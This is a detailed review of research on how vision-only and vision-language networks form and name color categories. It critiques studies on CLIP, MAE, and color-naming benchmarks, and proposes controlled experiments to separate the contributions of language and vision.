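partial correlation = (r₁ − r₂r₃) / √((1 − r₂²)(1 − r₃²))

Here r₁ is the correlation between the network and the human model, r₂ between the network and color distance, and r₃ between the human model and color distance. If these were 0.6, 0.5 and 0.7, the partial correlation would be 0.40, about a third lower than the original 0.6. The table shows their results for the six vision-only networks, using chips drawn as shaded spheres.

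| Network | Training | Category match | Graded match | Graded match beyond color distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE-large | Filling in hidden parts of images | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| MAE-base | Filling in hidden parts of images | 0.32 | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| DINOv2-base | Matching another copy's output | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.25 |
| DINOv2-large | Matching another copy's output | 0.28 | 0.55 | 0.23 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet classes | 0.29 | 0.56 | 0.24 |
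| ViT-L | ImageNet classes | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.16 |

The differences in category match are too small to separate the networks reliably, but the two MAE networks are clearly ahead on both graded measures. Akbarinia's networks for reproducing and cleaning up images were among the worst, so the two experiments appear to give conflicting results on whether reconstructing images produces human-like color.

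Filling in a missing region requires a network to infer what belongs there, while removing noise may need only the nearby pixels. Igali and Shamoi suggest that training a network to rebuild pixels makes it more likely to preserve color accurately. They caution that their networks also differed in training images and other settings, so the training task may not be the cause.

The human model could also favor MAE because it calculates hue, saturation and intensity directly from RGB before assigning categories. The partial correlation removes what the human model shares with perceptual color distance, but some of the remaining structure may come from this conversion rather than from human judgment. A network that preserved RGB values well could then score highly without sharing people's categories. Comparing each network with plain distances in hue, saturation and intensity would test this.

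A separate test with photographs suggests that the training task affects which colors a network represents. Igali and Shamoi trained linear probes to identify the color of either the main object or the background. In the ImageNet and DINOv2 networks, accuracy was 7 to 11 percentage points higher for the object, while in the MAE networks the difference was at most 2 points. Tests that use a single colored shape on a gray background can't detect this difference, so a network's score on color chips may not predict how well it handles color in a crowded scene.

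A network can also group colors as people do without telling them apart as people do. In *Do Vision Encoders Exhibit Human-like Color Thresholds?*, Ehab, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues (2026) tested about 50 image encoders around 18 reference colors. For each reference, they took 250 colors that people should find indistinguishable from it and 250 that people should be able to tell apart from it. They then counted how many of the 250 colors closest to the reference in the encoder's activity were among those that people should find indistinguishable.

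The overlap score is the number of colors in both sets divided by the number in at least one. The best encoder scored about 0.22, which Ehab and colleagues interpret as weak agreement with people. But choosing 250 of the 500 colors at random would put about 125 in both sets and 375 in at least one, giving a score of about 0.33. A score below chance is hard to reconcile with their finding that the encoders' similarity patterns partly follow the shape of the human regions. Until someone explains this discrepancy, the result is weak evidence about how closely the encoders match human thresholds.

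### Do object labels bring language in?

A reviewer of the paper by de Vries and colleagues asked whether ImageNet's object labels should count as part of language acquisition. The researchers replied that the network only had to assign images to object classes and never had to communicate about color. It was therefore not trained directly on color words, but people still decided which objects should have separate names.

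The Taskonomy networks offer a partial test of whether networks need category labels to develop human-like color categories. Zamir and colleagues calculated the correct answers for many tasks from three-dimensional scans of buildings, without human labeling. Networks trained on tasks about three-dimensional shape still had moderately human-like color categories, which suggests that category labels aren't necessary. For tasks that did need labels, such as recognizing types of scene, Zamir and colleagues generated them with existing recognition methods, which draw on collections that people had labeled. Networks trained on these semantic tasks were therefore indirectly exposed to human categories. They matched people best, which could be due to either the labels or the nature of the tasks.

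The results for MAE and DINOv2 support the same conclusion, since these networks matched human color categories about as well as the two trained on ImageNet's classes. But their scores of 0.28 to 0.36 are modest, and a more sensitive test might find differences. A cleaner experiment would train copies of one network on the same photographs, giving object labels to some copies and not others, and test every copy with both moving bands and focal colors.

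De Vries and colleagues propose collecting images from different cultures and checking whether networks trained on them develop the local color categories. The experiment would need to control the object labels as well as the images. If a network trained on images from Papua New Guinea also learned to label a local list of objects, a color boundary resembling Berinmo's could come from the colors in the surroundings or from the distinctions Berinmo speakers make between objects.

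## Testing what training on language adds

Networks described as vision-only are often trained on object labels, so comparing them with vision-language networks does not isolate the effect of language. The ideal test would train two networks with the same design, starting weights, photographs and amount of training, but give captions to only one. Any difference in their color categories would then come from the captions. The test would need several such pairs, each pair starting from different weights, to check that the result does not depend on one set of starting weights.

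*Is a Caption Worth a Thousand Images?* (2022) describes an experiment close to this design, though it did not test color categories. The researchers compared CLIP with SimCLR, a method that learns from images alone. Both methods train a network to pick out two items that belong together from many that do not. In CLIP the items are a photograph and its caption, and in SimCLR they are two altered versions of the same photograph. Both methods used the same image network, a ResNet-50, and the same photographs.

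They also had to account for a difference in how CLIP and SimCLR alter their training photographs, which matters especially for color. CLIP only resizes and crops them, but SimCLR also blurs and flips them, changes their colors at random and turns some of them gray. Training a network to match a color photograph with a gray copy encourages it to ignore color. So if CLIP had more human-like color categories than an ordinary SimCLR network, the captions might have nothing to do with it.

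### ImageNet networks and CLIP

Akbarinia made the most direct comparison for color, using two network designs, ResNet50 and ViT-B32. ViT-B32 is a transformer, which divides an image into patches and relates them to one another. One version of each design was trained on ImageNet's object labels and another as part of CLIP. Akbarinia applied the odd-one-out test to the image layers of all four networks, then tested CLIP again with its text component choosing among eight color words. The table also includes the best of the Taskonomy networks.

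| System | Match with human names | Approximate number of the 209 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest focal color in RGB | 68% | 142 |
| ImageNet ResNet50 | 68% | 142 |
| Best ImageNet network | 76% | 159 |
| Best Taskonomy network | 82% | 171 |
| CLIP, image layers only | 89% | 186 |
| CLIP with its text component | 95% | 199 |

CLIP's image layers score 13 percentage points higher than the best ImageNet network, and the text component adds another 6. The project page, *Categorical Colour Perception in artificial networks*, reports 85% for vision-only networks, but no vision-only network in the published article scored that high.

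Akbarinia concludes that vision accounts for about 80% of human color categories and language for the rest. But we cannot divide up the scores this way, because a rule with no training already matches 68%. The rule does make different mistakes from the networks. On a picture of a rainbow, it made the blue and orange bands far too wide, and unlike the networks, it did much worse when only confident answers counted. Calculating the distances in five other color spaces, including CIELAB, gave similar results, so the 68% does not depend on using RGB.

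The choice of vision-only network also affects how much training on language seems to add. The two ImageNet networks differed by 8 points, although they were trained on the same task. CLIP's lead shrinks from 13 points to 7 when it is compared with the best Taskonomy network.

On a graded measure, nearly all of CLIP's advantage is already present in its image layers. In the comparison with British and German color naming, the ImageNet networks reached a correlation of only 0.35, while CLIP's image layers reached up to 0.63. Its text component reached 0.65, almost as high as the correlation between the two groups of people.

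Akbarinia takes the high scores of CLIP's image layers as evidence that color categories are independent of language, even if language influences how they develop. They are independent only in the sense that CLIP does not need text during the test. Its image layers learned from captions, so their 89% score cannot show what vision achieves without language.

The text component may help mainly with particular boundaries. In a rainbow example, a middle layer put almost all the pinks in the purple category, and the text component separated them. The text test also replaces focal colors with words, so some of the 6 points could come from that change.

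### More images and English captions

CLIP also learned from a much larger and more varied set of images than the ImageNet networks, which alone could explain its lead. Xie and Alanwar (2026) report in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* that visual representations learned without any language now match those learned with it. *Seeing What Tastes Good* (2025) similarly found that, given enough data, strong vision, language and vision-language models represent object attributes in highly correlated ways. Neither result concerns color categories, but both make it risky to credit captions for CLIP's advantage over networks that saw far fewer images.

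A separate problem is that the human standard came from English color names. According to *Semantic and Expressive Variation in Image Captions Across Languages* (2023), most vision-language models train mainly on English captions, and developers often filter out the rest. Captions that mention a red car or a pink dress teach a network the same vocabulary that Akbarinia used to score it. Scoring the same networks against languages with other color boundaries, such as Berinmo, would help show what CLIP learned. If its lead disappeared, the captions had probably taught it English categories, but if the lead remained, they had probably improved its handling of color more generally.

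ImageNet's labels bias the comparison in the opposite direction. Because the labels contain some language, Akbarinia compared models trained on a little language with models trained on a lot, and may have underestimated language's total effect.

### Agreement among 21 networks

Gokan and Shapiro compared more networks, some trained only on images and others on images and language. They used how well each layer separated hues of equal brightness to estimate which hues were most typical of a category.

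Gokan and Shapiro report that language gave the networks a shared set of color categories after very little training, so further training could produce more nuanced ones. Language also made color representations change more gradually from layer to layer. It amplified minor distinctions that were already present without it, rather than introducing new categories. They call this amplification "refining", using the word more loosely than in the sense of splitting categories without crossing their boundaries.

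The agreement between networks is consistent with what Garside and colleagues inferred from their macaques, that something such as language is needed to make individuals' categories agree. But the networks learned from similar English captions, and any shared training signal could make them more alike. A stronger test would compare networks trained on captions in different languages. If those networks also agreed, a shared vocabulary could not explain the agreement.

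The claim that language adds no new categories is harder to assess, because the abstract gives no lower limit for a "minor" distinction. A network's responses around the hue circle are never perfectly even, so a tester who accepts very slight irregularities will find one near almost any boundary. Gokan and Shapiro would have a stronger case if they could use the image-only networks to predict which boundaries language will strengthen.

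Models that learn from text without images show what language alone can supply. *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo, 2026) tested five text-only models and one vision-language model on color descriptions in up to ten languages. At each layer, it compared the similarities between descriptions with the CIELAB distances between the colors described. On a scale where 1 means an identical pattern, the match was between 0 and 0.2. The match between descriptions of the same colors in two languages was higher, between 0.15 and 0.7, though it declined in later layers.

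Text therefore seems to give a model relations among color words that are partly shared across languages but only weakly match how colors look. This fits the idea that captions work on distinctions that images supply. The low scores may also reflect the descriptions, because when two speakers call different shades "dark green", a model that receives only their words cannot distinguish the shades.

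### One label or two

The simulated brain built by Tomasello and colleagues comes closer to the ideal test than CLIP does, because its English-like and Russian-like versions began as exact copies. Before copying it, the researchers presented two shades of blue and two of green to its visual area, and separately presented word sounds to its hearing and speech areas. After copying it, they activated colors and words together, which linked each color to its label by strengthening connections between neurons that were active at the same time. The copies differed only in their labels for the blues. The English-like copy learned one label for both shades, and the Russian-like copy learned a label for each. Both copies learned a single label for the greens.

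After this training, the researchers presented the colors alone and measured the distance between the patterns of activity for the two blues. They also counted the neurons that responded to both shades and those that responded to only one. The table gives averages for the visual areas.

| Stage | Distance between the blues | Neurons shared by both shades | Neurons specific to one shade |
|---|---|---|---|
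| Before labels | 7.27 | 5.5 | 26.4 |
| One label | 7.02 | 14.2 | 24.7 |
| Two labels | 7.62 | 6.0 | 29.1 |

A shared label brought the two blues closer together, and separate labels moved them apart. The distance between the greens, which served as a control, fell almost equally in both copies, from 7.18 to 6.76 in the English-like copy and to 6.75 in the Russian-like copy, as expected if the labels caused the changes in the blues.

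The effect was much larger across all ten areas that the researchers analyzed, where the distance between the blues was 7.92 with one label and 11.93 with two. However, these include the hearing and speech areas, where two shades with the same label shared almost all their active neurons. Seeing a color reactivated its word, so much of the larger difference is probably between the words themselves. This resembles the result for the Russian speakers, whose advantage disappeared when they rehearsed digits. In the network, though, the smaller change in the visual areas shows that labels also altered how it represented the colors.

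The simulation cannot show whether some boundaries are easier to learn than others. Tomasello and colleagues chose which neurons responded to each shade, giving similar shades overlapping sets of neurons, and did not use measured color distances. The simulation also has only two blues, so there is no range of shades along which a boundary could move. Two labels for the greens would presumably have separated them in the same way, since nothing in the design makes blue more natural to divide than green.

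Experiments with ordinary networks also show that labels can reshape a representation. In *Categorical Perception* (2020), researchers trained networks to classify simple artificial stimuli, handwritten digits and photographs of animals. After training, items near a class boundary were further apart in the networks' activity than items within a class, and the effect was stronger in deeper layers. *Category learning in deep neural networks* (2025) extends the mathematical account of this stretching from biological to artificial networks. A tester should therefore expect a greater distance at a color boundary after training on color labels, whether or not the boundary was there before.

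### Language supervision and the brain's response to objects

Research on objects has better-controlled comparisons than existing research on color. In *Language learning shapes visual category-selectivity in deep neural networks*, Lu and Wang (2025) took a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and trained it further on the same photographs, this time also requiring it to produce a numerical representation of language for each image. They then looked for units that responded more to one kind of image, such as faces, than to the others.

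In a late layer, the share of units selective for faces rose from 2.0% to 7.0%, and the share selective for places rose from 0.8% to 3.1%. But each unit's preference was weaker, so the information about categories was spread over more units. CLIP differed from the original network in the same ways. Language can therefore change how a network stores a category without necessarily moving the category's boundary. A tester who looked only for strongly selective units might wrongly conclude that language had weakened the category. Giving the original network the same extra training without the language task would help confirm that language was the cause.

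Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Combined evidence from artificial neural networks and human brain-lesion models*, asked whether training on language makes networks more like the human visual system. They compared three networks with the same ResNet-50 design: CLIP's image network, one trained on ImageNet labels, and MoCo, which learns from images alone. For each pair of objects, they measured how differently each network responded to the two, and used brain scans to measure how differently people's visual cortex responded. They then calculated how well CLIP predicted the differences in brain response after removing what the other two networks also predicted.

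CLIP made a contribution of its own in all four sets of scans. The scans were of deaf people naming objects in sign language, hearing people naming them aloud, people judging whether fruits and vegetables shown in gray are typically red, and three people viewing 720 kinds of object. But CLIP had again learned from more images. When Chen and colleagues compared a version of CLIP with a SimCLR network trained on the same 15 million images, the advantage disappeared in both sets of scans of people naming objects. This version of CLIP was much worse at recognizing objects than the original, so the comparison may understate what captions contribute.

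Their second line of evidence came from 33 stroke patients. The visual cortex matched CLIP less well, and MoCo better, in patients with more damage to the nerve fibers linking it to the left angular gyrus, a region involved in language. The condition of these fibers correlated with CLIP's own contribution at 0.41, and at 0.34 for a version of CLIP trained on the same images as SimCLR. Fibers leading to the corresponding region on the right side of the brain, which is less specialized for language, showed no reliable relationship.

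This finding suggests that the visual cortex draws on language while people look at objects, and a larger set of training images does not easily explain it. The evidence is fragile, however, because Chen and colleagues tested the fibers to six language regions and only those to the left angular gyrus gave a significant result (p = 0.020). Multiplying that p-value by six to correct for the number of tests gives 0.12, which is not significant. The experiment also did not test color categories, since the patients saw gray pictures and had to remember the colors.

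A comparison with macaques gives similar evidence. Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed the same images to people and macaques and found that CLIP better predicted the human visual responses, while MoCo better predicted the monkeys'. But language is not the only difference between the species. The human responses also reflected how people use objects as tools, and the researchers measured them with brain scans but recorded the monkeys' responses electrically.

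### Creating categories or selecting among them

Language might create color categories, putting a boundary wherever the vocabulary has one, or it might strengthen some of the distinctions that vision already makes. In either case, training on English captions would make a network's categories more like those of English speakers, so tests using English alone cannot show which explanation is right.

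Captions with an unnatural color vocabulary could test whether language creates perceptual categories or only selects among divisions already present in vision. Suppose that in a network trained only on images, the activity for neighboring hues usually differs by 1.0 units, but by 1.2 at the boundary between blue and green. A researcher could train one copy of the network on captions that separate blue from green, and another on captions that split the greens in the middle, where the gap is 1.0. If language creates categories, the gap at the captions' boundary might grow to about 2.0 in both copies. If language only selects, the gap might grow to 2.0 in the first copy but barely change in the second.

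A flexible network can probably learn either vocabulary eventually, as the experiments on labels suggest, so the researcher should also record how quickly each gap grows. If the unnatural boundary took far more training to reach the same strength, vision would make some categories easier to learn without determining which ones a network can have. De Vries and colleagues used the same reasoning when they searched for the color categories that a network learned fastest.

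A less artificial version of the test would use real languages, training matched networks on the same photographs with captions in either English or Russian and then comparing their color categories. No published experiment appears to have done this. The closest is *Semantic and Expressive Variation in Image Captions Across Languages*, which covers seven languages, including Russian, Japanese and Korean. It found that models trained on captions in one language did clearly better on test captions in that language, but it did not examine where the models divided colors.

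Translated vocabularies alone might not explain a difference between such networks. In the same research, sets of captions in several languages mentioned 46% more objects and 67% more attributes than sets in a single language, which suggests that speakers of different languages describe different things in the same picture. A network trained on Russian captions might therefore divide blue differently because of what the captions mention, rather than because Russian has two words for it.

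To avoid this, a researcher could start with one set of English captions and change only the color words. In one version, a program would replace "blue" with one of two invented words, depending on how light the object in the photograph was. In another, it would shift every color word's range by the same amount around the hue circle, which would move the boundaries but keep the vocabulary just as orderly. A final version would have no color words. If a network trained on that final version still had more human-like color categories than a network trained on the photographs alone, the improvement would have to come from the captions' information about things other than color.

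## Asking vision-language models to name colors

Most users encounter a model's color categories when they show it a color and ask for the name. Tests of the network's inner layers do not show what it will answer. To agree with an English speaker, the model has to encode the color correctly, group it as English speakers do, have learned the word, and output it rather than alternatives such as *light blue* or *turquoise*. A wrong name can come from a failure at any of these steps.

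### Free naming and fixed lists

A tester can let the model answer freely or make it choose from a list. In *Color Names in Vision-Language Models*, Gomez-Villa and colleagues used free naming. They showed each of 957 colors as a plain square, asked "What would you call this color?" 100 times, and told the model to give only a name in everyday language. A model picks its words partly at random from the probable ones, so its answers can differ, and how much they differ shows how consistently it names the color. The tables cover six models, though the text sometimes counts five. All date from 2024 or 2025 and have 7 to 9 billion parameters, which was small even then.

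Imel and Zaslavsky asked 39 language models to name the 330 standard chips and allowed only 14 answers, the eleven basic English color terms plus *peach*, *lavender* and *maroon*. These 14 were the most common names in an earlier experiment with American English speakers, so every answer had a counterpart in the human data.

Giving a model a list of allowed color names makes its answers easy to score but hides some of what it would have said. A model that would have answered *teal* has to choose *blue* or *green*, and a model with no idea still gives an answer. Imel and Zaslavsky first repeated the question up to ten times until a model gave an allowed word. Among the models with downloadable weights, only Llama 3.3 70B produced usable answers this way, so for all of these models they based the answer on the probability the model assigned to each of the 14 allowed words. This method produces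 a color name even when the model would have written something else entirely, so a chaotic map of color names may partly reflect a failure to follow instructions.

Free naming is harder to score. *GardenBench* (2026) includes photographs of paint palettes, asks the model to list the colors, and accepts only an exact match with the correct list. A model that answers *navy* for a paint listed as *dark blue* is marked wrong, as is one that answers *red*. A tester has to decide which names count as the same color before they can learn about categories from free answers.

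### High scores on the clearest colors

Gomez-Villa and colleagues got their accuracy scores from a separate experiment with the 330 standard chips. This time they asked for a single word, with no compounds or modifiers such as *light*. They compared the answers with human data for 111 highly saturated, typical chips, on which people agree most. For the full set, they used two computational models of color naming, NICE and one by Benavente and colleagues.

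| Model (2024–2025) | 111 typical chips | All 330 chips, NICE | All 330 chips, Benavente |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM4.1V 9B | 100% | 78% | 76% |
| Molmo 7B | 98% | 82% | 83% |
| JanusPro 7B | 98% | 81% | 81% |
| InternVL2.5 8B | 94% | 74% | 70% |
| MiniCPM V4.5 | 88% | 64% | 66% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83% | 65% | 65% |

Every model did worse on the full set, and the full-set scores understate the drop on the other chips because they include the 111 easy ones. If NICE gives those 111 chips the same names as people do, GLM4.1V got all of them right and only about 66% of the other 219. GLM4.1V ranked first on the typical chips but third or lower on the full set, behind Molmo and JanusPro.

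Some of the drop may come from the standards. Both computational models are fitted to human judgments, but their labels are uncertain for chips that people disagree about, and InternVL2.5's score differs by 4 points depending on which model is the standard. The agreement between NICE and the Benavente model on the same chips would give a rough upper limit on scores. The one-word prompt may also have lowered some models' scores, since it allowed answers such as *teal*, which cannot match a standard with only eleven basic terms unless the tester first assigns them to blue or green.

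### Twenty-one shared words

In the larger experiment, Gomez-Villa and colleagues looked at which words the models used, without scoring them against people's answers. The models had 21 names in common, which made up 67.7% of the answers. Eleven were the basic English color terms, and the others were *peach*, *magenta*, *lavender*, *teal*, *turquoise*, *olive*, *maroon*, *tan*, *coral* and *beige*. The researchers suggest that the shared names reflect perceptual categories that emerge naturally from training on images and text. But these are common English words, and models trained on similar English text would probably share them whatever their visual categories were.

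The models differed more in how finely they named colors. Over 88% of the answers from GLM4.1V and MiniCPM were among the 21 shared names, compared with roughly half of those from Qwen2.5 and JanusPro. Most of the other names were basic color terms with a modifier. For example, GLM4.1V called a wide range of shades *blue*, while Qwen2.5 divided them into *light blue*, *blue* and *dark blue*. If every shade that Qwen2.5 calls some kind of blue is also called *blue* by GLM4.1V, then Qwen2.5's categories subdivide GLM4.1V's, and the outer boundary of blue is the same for both models.

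A follow-up experiment suggests that this choice of words depends partly on the language component. The researchers compared four sizes of InternVL whose image components had the same design but whose language components had 1, 2, 8 and 14 billion parameters. The color names changed with size, but not steadily. The shared names made up 73% of answers at the smallest size, 60% at 8 billion and 79% at 14 billion. *Brown* fell from 10% of answers at the smallest size to 3% at 8 billion.

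Gomez-Villa and colleagues also measured how much hue, saturation and brightness each contributed to the choice of name. For the shared names, hue accounted for between 58% and 74% of the total mutual information. Brightness accounted for 31% in Qwen2.5, compared with about 15% in the other models. But the comparison somewhat favors hue, because the researchers divided it into 20 bins and the other two properties into 10 each, and finer bins can carry more information.

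### How often a model repeats itself

With 100 answers per color, the researchers could measure stability, the share of answers that gave the most common name. For GLM4.1V, 30 names were each the answer for some color at least half the time, and 24 were the answer for some color every time. JanusPro had 37 names that met the first threshold but only 2 that met the second, and Qwen2.5 had 14 and 2. The researchers conclude that models with richer vocabularies use them less consistently.

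A model can place a color consistently in one category even when its naming stability is low. Suppose it calls one patch *light blue* 45 times, *sky blue* 35 times and *blue* 20 times. Its stability is only 45%, but every answer is a kind of blue. A tester can check for this by calculating stability for the full names and again after reducing each name to its basic term. If the second figure is much higher, much of the variation is in how the model describes the color, not in which category it assigns.

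The researchers also measured consistency by how far apart in hue the colors with the same name were. Green had the widest spread in every model, while yellow and orange had narrow ones. But as Igali and Shamoi point out, people's green category also covers much more of the color range than their yellow category does. A wide category can still be consistent, and here the width makes the models more like people.

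If speakers disagree about what to call a chip, a model that gives the majority's name 100 times out of 100 does not reflect that disagreement. People's color boundaries are flexible, as Toganas and colleagues note, so a model's answers should vary more near them. Even then, 100 answers from one model show only that model's uncertainty, while a survey of 100 people also captures lasting differences between speakers.

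### The same colors in nine other languages

Gomez-Villa and colleagues translated the free-naming prompt into nine languages and counted the color names that all the models used in each.

| Language | Names used by every model |
|---|---|
| Chinese | 22 |
| English | 21 |
| Spanish | 13 |
| German | 9 |
| Russian | 8 |
| Italian, Portuguese | 7 each |
| French, Japanese, Korean | 6 each |

The researchers attribute the gaps to training data that favors English and Chinese. They note that Spanish has about twice as many shared names as the closely related Italian, Portuguese and French, which would be surprising if the languages themselves caused the gaps.

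Uneven training data is a plausible cause, but the count is a poor measure of vocabulary because it excludes any word that even one model fails to use. The German and French lists have no word for green, although green was the second most frequently mentioned color in German answers and the most frequently mentioned in French. The Portuguese list includes *verde claro* (light green) but not *verde*. At least some models clearly had a word for green in each language, but perhaps one model always added a modifier or answered in the wrong language. The researchers acknowledge that including models that are weaker in a language shortens its list.

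The experiment also did not test where the models put the boundaries between these words. The Italian list includes *azzurro*, for example, but this does not show that the models use it for the same blues as Italian speakers do. Some evidence on this comes from models that read color codes as text. According to Imel and Zaslavsky, *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* found that several models, including GPT-4, could reproduce both English and Russian color naming this way.

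A tester could show a model a series of blues from light to dark and ask it to name each one in Russian, to find where its answers switch from *goluboy* to *siniy*. Asking the same model to choose between *light blue* and *dark blue* in English would show whether the boundary depends on the language of the question. Even in people, the boundary does not always depend on language, since the English and Russian speakers tested by Winawer and colleagues divided the blues in almost the same place.

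### The same color on different objects

People rarely ask a model about a plain square of color, so Gomez-Villa and colleagues also rendered three-dimensional geometric shapes, such as cubes and spheres, and everyday objects, such as a mug, a sofa and a teddy bear, in all 957 colors. Qwen2.5 used one of the 21 shared names in 55% of its answers about plain squares and 90% of its answers about objects. InternVL3 added modifiers such as *light* or *dark* in about 54% of its answers about sofas and 6.4% of its answers about cubes.

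These large effects on wording may not be effects on categories. A model that says *dark green* for a sofa and *green* for a cube has put both in the green category. Shading could also explain the different names. Light falls unevenly on a three-dimensional surface, so a sofa with many folds contains a different mix of shades from a cube painted the same color. A tester could separate the effects of shading and object identity by cutting a small patch from each rendered surface and asking the model to name its color without seeing the object. If the names still differed, shading would be the more likely cause.

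Human color vocabulary also varies between kinds of object. In *Semantic Context Matters*, Yerkin, Kadyrgali and colleagues (2026) sorted color names from cosmetics, Crayola art supplies and car paints into 86 color categories. The cosmetics names were concentrated among reds and oranges, and the car names among blues, blacks and grays. This partly reflects which colors companies sell, and the names came from catalogs, not from people looking at the products. Still, the difference is a reason not to treat every effect of an object on color naming as a fault in the model. To tell whether InternVL3's treatment of sofas is unusual, a tester would need the color names people give for the same images.

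### Color codes and image patches

Imel and Zaslavsky tested whether models name a color differently when they receive it as numbers rather than as an image. In the text version, the prompt gave each color chip's RGB values on a scale from 0 to 1, such as [0.74, 0.13, 0.20] for a red. Models that accept images also received each chip as a colored square. The researchers compared each model's names with those of American English speakers using NID, which measures the distance between two groupings.

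Agreement with English varied widely. It was generally higher in larger models and in those with instruction tuning, which is further training on following requests. Gemini 2.0 and the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 27B came close to English, but no model matched it perfectly. Llama 3.3 70B did not match English well, despite being large and instruction-tuned. Many of the models without instruction tuning produced maps with no coherent categories.

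One model's training history suggests that some of these failures came from trouble doing the task rather than from a lack of English color categories. Imel and Zaslavsky tested saved versions of Olmo 2 32B from different points in its training. Its match with English rose only slightly during the long first stage, on up to 6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), but jumped after 1,000 steps of a second stage that included examples of following instructions. The model had already been trained on an enormous amount of English by then, so it may mainly have learned how to answer the question, though it could also have learned English color categories in those 1,000 steps.

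Showing the colors as images helped smaller models but did not help larger ones, and sometimes made them worse. This is likely because RGB codes often appear beside color names in online text, so a model can learn the association without using vision. Two other results support this explanation. Telling the model that the numbers were RGB values could improve its answers, and the four best models did worse with CIELAB values, which are probably much rarer in ordinary text.

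A good score with color codes is therefore weak evidence about how a model categorizes colors in images. Comparing its answers for codes and images is more useful for finding the source of its errors. If a model names a chip correctly from its code but not from its image, it has learned which colors the word covers, and the problem probably lies in how it processes the image.

Olmo 2 32B, which was given colors as codes, and Qwen 2.5 VL 7B, which was given them as images, produced fairly orderly color categories that did not resemble those of English. Their category maps resembled that of Mayoruna, a language in the World Color Survey. Imel and Zaslavsky suggest that such models may have human-like categories even though they fail to reproduce English ones.

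This is possible, but with 110 languages to compare, one may match by chance, so the match would need a rotation test. A tester should also check whether the models can use the English words they left out, because a model that does not produce *purple* unprompted may still be able to pick out the purple chips.

### Finding the cause of a wrong name

Suppose a model answers *blue* for a chip that nearly all English speakers call green. The model might be inconsistent, lack a suitable word, misperceive the chip, or have a blue category that extends further than the English one. Repeating the question, changing the available words, and testing the model without color names should distinguish these causes.

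| Cause | Same question repeated | Different wording or word list | Test without color names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inconsistency | Answers vary between *blue* and *green* | The most common answer may change | Groupings also vary |
| Narrow vocabulary | Answers are stable | A more suitable word, once offered, replaces *blue* | The model separates the chip from typical blues |
| Perceptual error | Answers may be stable or vary | The error remains | The model confuses colors that people easily tell apart |
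| Different category | Answers are stable | The boundary stays in place | The model tells the colors apart but groups the chip with blues |

For the test without names, a tester can show the chip beside a typical blue and a typical green and ask which it matches better, then ask whether the chip and the blue are identical. Testing neighboring chips also helps, because a different category should shift a whole stretch of the boundary, while a perceptual error may affect only one chip. The error may also disappear when the tester changes the patch's size or background.

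Repeating a question is informative only if the model's answers can vary. Gomez-Villa and colleagues left each model's temperature, the setting that controls randomness, at its default. At a temperature of zero, a model almost always gives its most probable answer, so its answers will look stable even if it assigns *blue* a probability of 51% and *green* 49%. A tester then has to vary the wording or, where the developer makes the probabilities available, read them directly.

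*Benchmarking color judgment in multimodal LLMs with CIE-computable ground truth* (Yue, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) appears to be the most recent color-naming test. It covered eight models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the leading models of April 2026. The models named eight color patches, choosing from the eleven basic terms, as the simulated light changed from yellowish to bluish. They gave the same patch the same name in 68% to 85% of cases. A model can score well on this measure by being consistently wrong. Qwen3-VL-8B, a small model, reached 78% partly by answering *brown* for nearly every warm-toned patch.

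When Yue and colleagues counted only the patches a model had named correctly in ordinary daylight, seven of the eight models tied at 73%, and the newer models lost their lead. Only two or three patches per model qualified. Nearly every model gave the wrong name for yellow, purple and brown.

Much smaller models from 2025 named at least 83% of typical chips correctly, so it would be surprising if the leading models of 2026 could not name a yellow patch. The fault may lie in the answer key, which Yue and colleagues computed by finding the nearest reference color to each patch in CIELAB, without asking people to name the patches. Eight models from five companies missed the same patches, which is a reason to suspect the key as well as the models. A lone patch also gives little clue to the color of the light, so people might change their answers too. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that without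 human results they cannot say the models are worse than people.

In another of their tasks, which did not require color names, the models saw three patches and had to say whether the first differed more from the second or the third. In 24 trials, GPT-5.4 was right 92% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each right 88% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. These models compared colors fairly well but scored badly on naming them, which is evidence against a general failure to see color. However, the two tasks used different patches, and the researchers tried only one prompt for each, at a temperature of zero.

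Qwen3-VL-8B's *brown* is an example of a default answer, which can look like a very broad category. Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *Human-AI Perceptual Alignment by Playing Hues and Cues* by reversing the task. They gave 162 CLIP-style models 100 words, including names of foods, plants and pop-culture characters, and found which of 480 colors each model matched most closely to each word. They compared the results with 316 people's choices, using the disagreement among those people as a baseline. The models did well on concrete things with a typical color, but defaulted to blue for some abstract words.

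This does not mean that the models have a blue category containing abstract ideas. Similarly, a model that answers *brown* for many patches may not have a brown category that includes them all. To check, a tester can show the model all the patches together and ask which are brown. The model should select the same patches if brown is a true category for it, and fewer if *brown* is only a default answer.

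### Visual errors in current models

No published color-naming test appears to cover the leading models released since April 2026, so the scores above may understate what current models can do. Broader tests show that simple visual mistakes are now rarer but have not disappeared. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. The best five answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to answer correctly across repeated tries and close variants of a question. The highest score was 92.4%, which *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) attributes to GPT-6.2 Astra.

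Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers across all 18 models, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with these questions than with text. When a model names a color differently than people do, perceptual error is therefore a serious alternative to the explanation that the model has different color categories. Longer reasoning may not correct a color that the model misperceived at the start.

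The results do not show how often models misname colors. Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that at least one model had already gotten wrong, so difficult cases are more common in it than in ordinary use. One of their color questions shows a neon sign and asks for the color of the third letter of each word. A model that can name every color on the sign could still fail by picking the wrong letter.

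*An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) shows how much the type of visual task matters. In July 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 10.6% and Claude Fable 5 scored 3.5% on its 85 questions, which included counting shapes and tangled loops. People scored 96.1%. Such tasks require a viewer to keep track of many places in an image, while a color patch looks the same everywhere. A model that fails them may name plain patches well but could still give the wrong color for an object in a crowded picture because it looked at the wrong one.

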